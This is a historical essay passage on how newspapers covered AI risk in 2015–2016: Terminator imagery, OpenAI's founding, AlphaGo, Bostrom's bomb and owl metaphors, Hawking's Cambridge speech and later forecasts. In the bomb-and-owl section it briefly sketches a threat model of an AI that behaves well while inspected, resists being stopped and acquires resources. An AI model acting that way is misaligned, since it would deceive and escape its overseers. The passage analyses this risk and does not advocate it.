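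Headlines about Musk's donation in January 2015 are a clearer case of journalists adding the science-fiction imagery themselves. The letter that prompted the donation was about research, and Musk's statement was about keeping AI beneficial. The Christian Science Monitor's headline was *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015), and Engadget's *Future of Life Institute* page has "Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet". Even the Oxford Martin School, which housed Bostrom's institute, had "evil AI" in its website headline.

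It is harder to establish how common this was. Jones writes that articles with combative headlines "almost always" mention *The Terminator*, and that it is difficult to find an article on AI without a film in its text or pictures. Jones gives no count for either claim, and the second is surely too strong, because the Guardian articles in the list include one about a Dyson vacuum cleaner. The word "Terminator" appears in one of the 68 Guardian headlines, two of the Sydney Morning Herald's and none of the New York Times's. The Guardian also ran a headline about "rogue AI and the paperclip apocalypse" in August 2014, so at least one editor thought readers would accept Bostrom's example instead.

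The pictures that run with articles may matter more than the headlines. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots* (2019), say that tabloids often illustrate even harmless AI stories with the T-800, the metal skeleton from the *Terminator* films. Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, also says that some articles carry such stills. Neither source gives a figure for the Guardian or the Observer.

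### Effects on readers and the question of bias

Cave and his coauthors surveyed 1,078 people in Britain about AI. Of the 622 who described it in their own words, 25% mentioned robots. Newspapers may have contributed, since Jones found that many articles use "artificial intelligence" in the opening paragraphs and then switch to "robot". Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and two named *The Terminator*. Spielberg's *AI: Artificial Intelligence* came up six times, perhaps because of its title.

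People could absorb an idea from a film without naming it. About 44% had heard that AI might make computers more powerful than people, and 45% found the idea concerning, while 7% found it exciting. Poorer and less educated people read more tabloids, but 39% of them had heard the idea, compared with 47% of better-off people. This surprised Cave and colleagues, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if tabloid pictures were the main source of the idea. It is evidence against the simple explanation that the pictures create the fear, but social class is only a rough guide to what someone reads. A proper test would be to show different readers the same article with different pictures.

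Some researchers doubt that the coverage was gloomy. In a 2020 study cited in *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), Garvey and Maskal used software to score the emotional tone of AI news from 1956 to 2018, and found no support for the belief that it was negative. They call this belief the "Terminator Syndrome" and argue that it discourages AI scientists from talking to journalists and the public. Coverage of AI in medicine is especially positive. In *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, 78 of 90 newspaper articles on health AI, ten of them from the Guardian, were positive and four were negative. However, *The guarded engagement loop* cites a more recent global study in which most headlines were neutral but negative ones outnumbered positive ones.

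These results are compatible with the complaint about pictures. The software scores only words, so a hopeful article about cancer scans would count as positive even with a picture of a T-800 above it. Tone is also a poor measure of accuracy. *An Alien in the Newsroom* argues that the important difference is between realistic and exaggerated coverage, and that hopeful articles can exaggerate too. This distinction matters a lot for Bostrom's argument, because an accurate account of it would be extremely negative.

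### OpenAI

On 11 December 2015 Musk, the investor Sam Altman and a group of researchers announced OpenAI, a non-profit AI laboratory. Its backers promised $1 billion but expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. In the founding statement, OpenAI (2015), they wrote that AI might eventually match people at almost every intellectual task, and that it was hard to imagine how much damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly". They wanted the world to have, by then, a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Bengio, who had questioned the intelligence explosion that January, was an adviser.

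The founders also wanted AI to be widely available. They would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents. The Financial Times article where Nerlich first saw OpenAI mentioned described it as a project that "shares its findings with everyone", a firmer promise than encouragement. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) presented openness as a way to prevent a takeover by an "AI superpower".

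Openness makes sense if the main danger is that one company or government will control a very powerful technology, but much less sense if nobody can control the machine, because publication gives it to more people, including the least careful. If each group with the technology had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be 1% with one group and about 39% with 50. The autonomous weapons letter, which Musk had signed in July, rests on similar reasoning, since its signatories feared that cheap weapons would spread to terrorists. Code costs even less to copy than a quadcopter, and it can't be recalled once it is published.

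The best reply is that the AI of 2015 was too weak for this to matter, and that publication let outsiders find mistakes. A laboratory could publish early work and become more secretive later. The founders seem to have left themselves this option. In the copy of their announcement that Conn posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (2015), they say AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The word "safely" is missing from the version now on OpenAI's website.

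## 2016: AlphaGo, the Bostrom interview and Hawking's Cambridge speech

### How AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol

In January 2016, DeepMind, which Google had bought two years earlier, announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional at the board game Go by five games to nil. In March, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A program can choose its moves by looking ahead, but in Go the possibilities multiply quickly. The first player can choose from 361 points and the second from 360, so there are about 130,000 ways to play the first two moves, compared with 400 in chess. It is also hard to tell who is winning partway through. A chess program can start by adding up the values of each side's pieces, because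 a queen is worth more than a pawn. In Go the stones are all the same, and the value of each depends on the stones around it.

AlphaGo used neural networks for both problems, trained on records of human games and on games the program played against itself. According to KubeDojo's *Chapter 48*, an online account of the program, AlphaGo treated the board as an image and looked for patterns in it. A policy network picked out the most promising moves, and a value network estimated who was likely to win from a given position, so the program didn't have to play every line to the end. The search used both networks to follow promising moves several turns ahead, evaluate the positions they led to and spend more time on the better ones. For a program looking four turns ahead, considering only the best five moves at each turn instead of 200 cuts the number of sequences from 1.6 billion to 625.

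Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions a second, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*. Hassabis said AlphaGo evaluated 10,000, in remarks recorded in the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016). AlphaGo won because it was better at choosing which positions to examine, which gives some support to Winfield's point that faster computers alone are not enough.

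The match took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March, with a prize of $1 million. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. Its move 37 in the second game "would never be played by a human player", according to the association's report. Lee won the fourth game with a surprise at move 78. AlphaGo had calculated almost no chance that Lee would play there, and a program that saves time by ignoring unlikely moves is vulnerable when one of them is good. It then lost points by playing several strange moves.

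Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, said the victory had come "a decade earlier than many predicted". Bostrom had made roughly that prediction in *Superintelligence*. In a passage that Terence Eden quotes in his *Book review*, Bostrom wrote that Go programs were improving by about one rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if this continued. The forecast was sensible, but it assumed a steady rate of improvement, and a better method led to faster progress.

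AlphaGo's success is much more relevant to when general AI might arrive than to whether anyone could control it. AlphaGo was a very narrow program that could not play chess, let alone do the work of an AI researcher.

### A game, a business or a warning

The British Go Association also kept a list of British media items about AlphaGo. It has 18 entries from the Guardian and three from the Observer between January and March. Most of the headlines are about the match.

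| Subject of the headline | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The match or the game | 13 | "AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol in third consecutive Go game" |
| Fear, ethics or effects on people | 4 | "The momentous advance in artificial intelligence demands a new set of ethics" |
| Rival companies and DeepMind's other work | 2 | "Sour grapes at Facebook over Google's AI victory" |
| How the program thinks | 2 | "The computer that learns by thinking" |

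On this evidence, the two newspapers treated AlphaGo mainly as a sporting event. None of the headlines mentions superintelligence or extinction, though the articles themselves may discuss the future of humanity. Go enthusiasts compiled the list, so it probably misses articles about AI that mention the match only partway through. It may also count one report of the second game twice.

One of the four headlines about fear, ethics and effects is on a Guardian leader, an unsigned article that gives the newspaper's own opinion: "Machines can't feel, but people will certainly feel their effect". That sounds more like a worry about jobs or daily life than about a machine with goals of its own. Another, from February, is on a profile of "the superhero of artificial intelligence" and raises the question of whether "this genius" can keep it in check. On 18 March, three days after the match ended, the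 Guardian ran "How much should we fear the rise of artificial intelligence?" The Sunday Times was less restrained, with "All systems Go for the robot takeover" on 13 March, the same day that the Observer called for new ethics.

The Financial Times gave more space to business, with headlines about Hassabis as "master of the new machine age" and investors who remained unconvinced. The Guardian did run one about the National Health Service being a much bigger challenge for DeepMind than Go.

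Academic studies of AlphaGo's publicity also found no wave of alarm. *Deep new* (Bory, 2019) compares the match with Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of Kasparov, which IBM and the broadcasters presented as a struggle between humanity and an obscure machine. In 2016 DeepMind and the media presented something closer to cooperation, and talked a lot about beauty and trust. Bory argues that AI companies use such stories to promote their products. Hassabis's posts fit this well, since they quote an American Go editor who called the match "a gift to Go" that brought people together in friendship.

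DeepMind did not control the whole story, though. Binder's *Technology as (Dis-)Enchantment* found that the game results, the audience's expectations and ideas about AI that people already shared drove the main storyline. A New Scientist headline from 16 March, "Google victory at Go stokes AI fear in Korea", suggests that the friendly version was not the only one in South Korea. Bory drew on newspapers, magazines, books, broadcasts and documentaries, and Binder on public material from the internet, so neither result measures the Guardian's coverage.

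### Bostrom in the Observer and the Financial Times

Tim Adams's interview with Bostrom appeared in the Observer in June, three months after the match. In the passage Nerlich quotes, Adams used Bostrom's comparison of humanity to small children playing with a bomb, who do not know when it will go off but can hear "a faint ticking sound" if they hold it to their ear. Adams added that for Bostrom the ticking "never completely goes away". The remark is well written, but it turns a claim about the world into a detail about Bostrom's temperament, and a reader could come away thinking of him mainly as an anxious man.

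Adams also wrote that the intelligence explosion happens when machines "much cleverer than us" begin to design other machines, but in Bostrom's argument it can start with a machine only about as good as a human AI researcher.

The bomb line in Adams's interview comes from near the end of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published two years earlier. Journalists liked it. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* used it in November 2015, and Thornhill (2016) quoted it and credited the book in *Artificial intelligence*, a long interview in the Financial Times of 14 July. The Financial Times also shortened it for a display quotation, which compared people to children with a bomb "before the prospect of AI". Bostrom had written "before the prospect of an intelligence explosion", so the shortened version extends his comparison to all AI, including programs that play Go.

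Journalists also tended to stop quoting too early. Chace gives more of the passage in an admiring blog review. Bostrom writes that the sensible thing for a child to do would be to put the bomb down, back out of the room and "contact the nearest adult". But it is very unlikely that *all* the children will have the sense to do this, and there is no adult. By this reasoning, simply stopping might not work, because one careless laboratory could undo the restraint of the others. Bostrom concludes that people will have to bring all their resourcefulness to the problem. The version about children and ticking leaves out both the reasoning and the call to work.

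### The bomb and the owl

Nerlich points out that Musk and many others also compared AI to bombs, and wonders whether this is "the right metaphor", but leaves readers to discuss it.

The image conveys two parts of Bostrom's argument well: nobody knows the timing, and the people handling the technology are not mature enough for it. It also suggests, correctly, that there may be no second attempt. But it leaves out his central worry, which is a machine that competently pursues a goal. A bomb has no goals, so it will not behave well while an engineer inspects it, try to stop someone from defusing it, or acquire resources so that it can explode more effectively.

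Bostrom also told Thornhill that it would be "a tragedy" if people never developed superintelligence, and that it might compress 40,000 years of human invention into a short time. This would surprise someone who knew only his bomb metaphor, because a bomb is no use to a child and the obvious policy is never to touch one.

*Superintelligence* opens with a better image, a fable about sparrows. The sparrows decide that an owl could make life easier by helping to build their nests and watching out for the cat, so most of them fly off to look for an owl's egg. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, thinks they should work out how to tame an owl first. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start with that. A few stay behind to work on taming, but soon find it very difficult without an owl to practise on. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished. Eden's *Book review* suggests the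 fable should be the end of the discussion.

That is too generous, but the fable includes most of what the bomb metaphor leaves out. The owl is useful, acts for itself, and grows up to be stronger than its owners. The fable also raises the question of which problem to solve first. It contains an objection to Bostrom's own programme too, because the sparrows who stay behind are trying to control something before anyone knows what it will be like, the same position Gordon described in his review of the book.

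The fable's main weakness is that owls eat small birds. The sparrows are in danger from an appetite the owl was born with, whereas Bostrom's paperclip machine has no appetite for people and gets its goal from its designers. Engineers might also have more influence over a machine's character than sparrows have over an owl's. The fable therefore shows why control matters better than it shows how control might fail. It also takes a page to tell, while the bomb comparison fits into a sentence, a large advantage in a newspaper.

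### Other things Bostrom said that summer

Thornhill's interview shows that there was much more to ask Bostrom. Bostrom said that some critics of the book thought the control problem would be easy or would never arise, while others thought it was impossible to solve. Both groups concluded that there was no point in working on it. Bostrom himself thought the problem might be hard but solvable, and that the work was worth doing whether the risk was 1% or 80%.

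That last claim is true of cheap precautions, such as paying a few dozen mathematicians, but it is less convincing for expensive ones. A government deciding whether to halt AI research would care a lot about the difference between 1% and 80%.

Bostrom also questioned the openness that OpenAI's founders had promised the previous December. He liked that OpenAI was a non-profit, but worried that less careful researchers would use published work to race ahead, or that dictators would use it for surveillance. He said nobody he knew wanted to publish the software for lethal autonomous weapons.

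Thornhill balanced Bostrom with an Oxford colleague who declined to be named and said that runaway superintelligence "would not even be in the top 10" of existential threats. An anonymous critic was an odd choice, since several well-known AI researchers were making similar criticisms in public.

At the end of August the Guardian published Olivia Solon's "The Rise of Robots: Forget Evil AI – the Real Risk is Far More Insidious" (Solon, 2016). The headline at least drops the malicious robot of the *Terminator* films, but it could introduce either Bostrom's argument, in which the machine isn't evil, or the case for worrying about more ordinary harms instead.

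### Hawking in Cambridge

On 19 October Hawking spoke at the launch of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research centre run by Cambridge with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* includes the full text of his short speech.

Hawking began by saying that there is "no deep difference" between what a brain and a computer can achieve, so computers can in theory match human intelligence and exceed it. He mentioned self-driving cars and the victory at Go as signs of what was coming. He said AI might help to end disease and poverty and to repair some of the damage industry had done to nature. Creating it could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, but also the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". He listed the risks of autonomous weapons, new ways for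 the few to oppress the many, and economic disruption, and added that AI might one day develop "a will of its own" in conflict with ours.

The phrase about a will is closer to Bostrom's view than Hawking's BBC warning of December 2014 was, because it at least identifies a conflict of aims. But it is still misleading, because it suggests a machine that becomes conscious and rebels.

Maggie Boden, an AI pioneer on the centre's advisory board, spoke at the same event about a different danger, that people would use AI uncritically despite its limitations.

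Silicon UK's *Stephen Hawking* reported that Hawking "seems to have mellowed his stance", but the evidence for this is thin. When Cambridge announced the grant for the centre, before it opened, CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* quoted him as saying that AI was "likely to be either the best or worst thing" ever to happen to humanity. In the speech he still said that AI "could" lead to extinction, the same word he had used on the BBC. He also presented the speech as a continuation of the call for more research that he and a few others had made in 2014, saying he was "very glad that someone was listening to me!"

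The main change was the occasion. In December 2014 Hawking was answering an interviewer's question, and one alarming sentence was repeated without the rest of his answer. In 2016 he was opening a research centre, where he would naturally talk about benefits, and he had prepared a line that covered both the good and the bad. Coverage still varied, and one publication treated the speech as a softening. The headline of ShortList's *Stephen Hawking believes A.I. could be the worst thing to happen* kept only the bad half of the line, above the advice "Run for the hills", although the article quoted both halves. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking* said he "sat on the proverbial fence".

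The Guardian seems to have reported both the hope and the warning in Hawking's speech. Business Insider's *Stephen Hawking hailed a new AI research centre* credits the newspaper as the source of the full "best, or the worst thing" quotation, and Silicon UK credits it as the source of Hawking's praise for the centre as crucial to the future of our species.

### The forecasts ten years later

In 2016 even people who took superintelligence seriously usually thought it was decades away. Thornhill reported the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's estimate that human-level machines had a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Thornhill's anonymous sceptic called superintelligence "a second half of the 21st century problem". Russell was more cautious about such dates. He liked to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in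 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard worked out how to do it the next day.

Forecast timelines are now much shorter. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In Bostrom's argument, the intelligence explosion begins at roughly this point. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, so Kurzweil's date of 2029 now looks fairly ordinary.

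Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. The group's forecast, like Bostrom's for Go, turned out to be too slow.

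The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down, though Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. In July 2016 Bostrom told the Financial Times that trying to introduce regulation "would be premature today".
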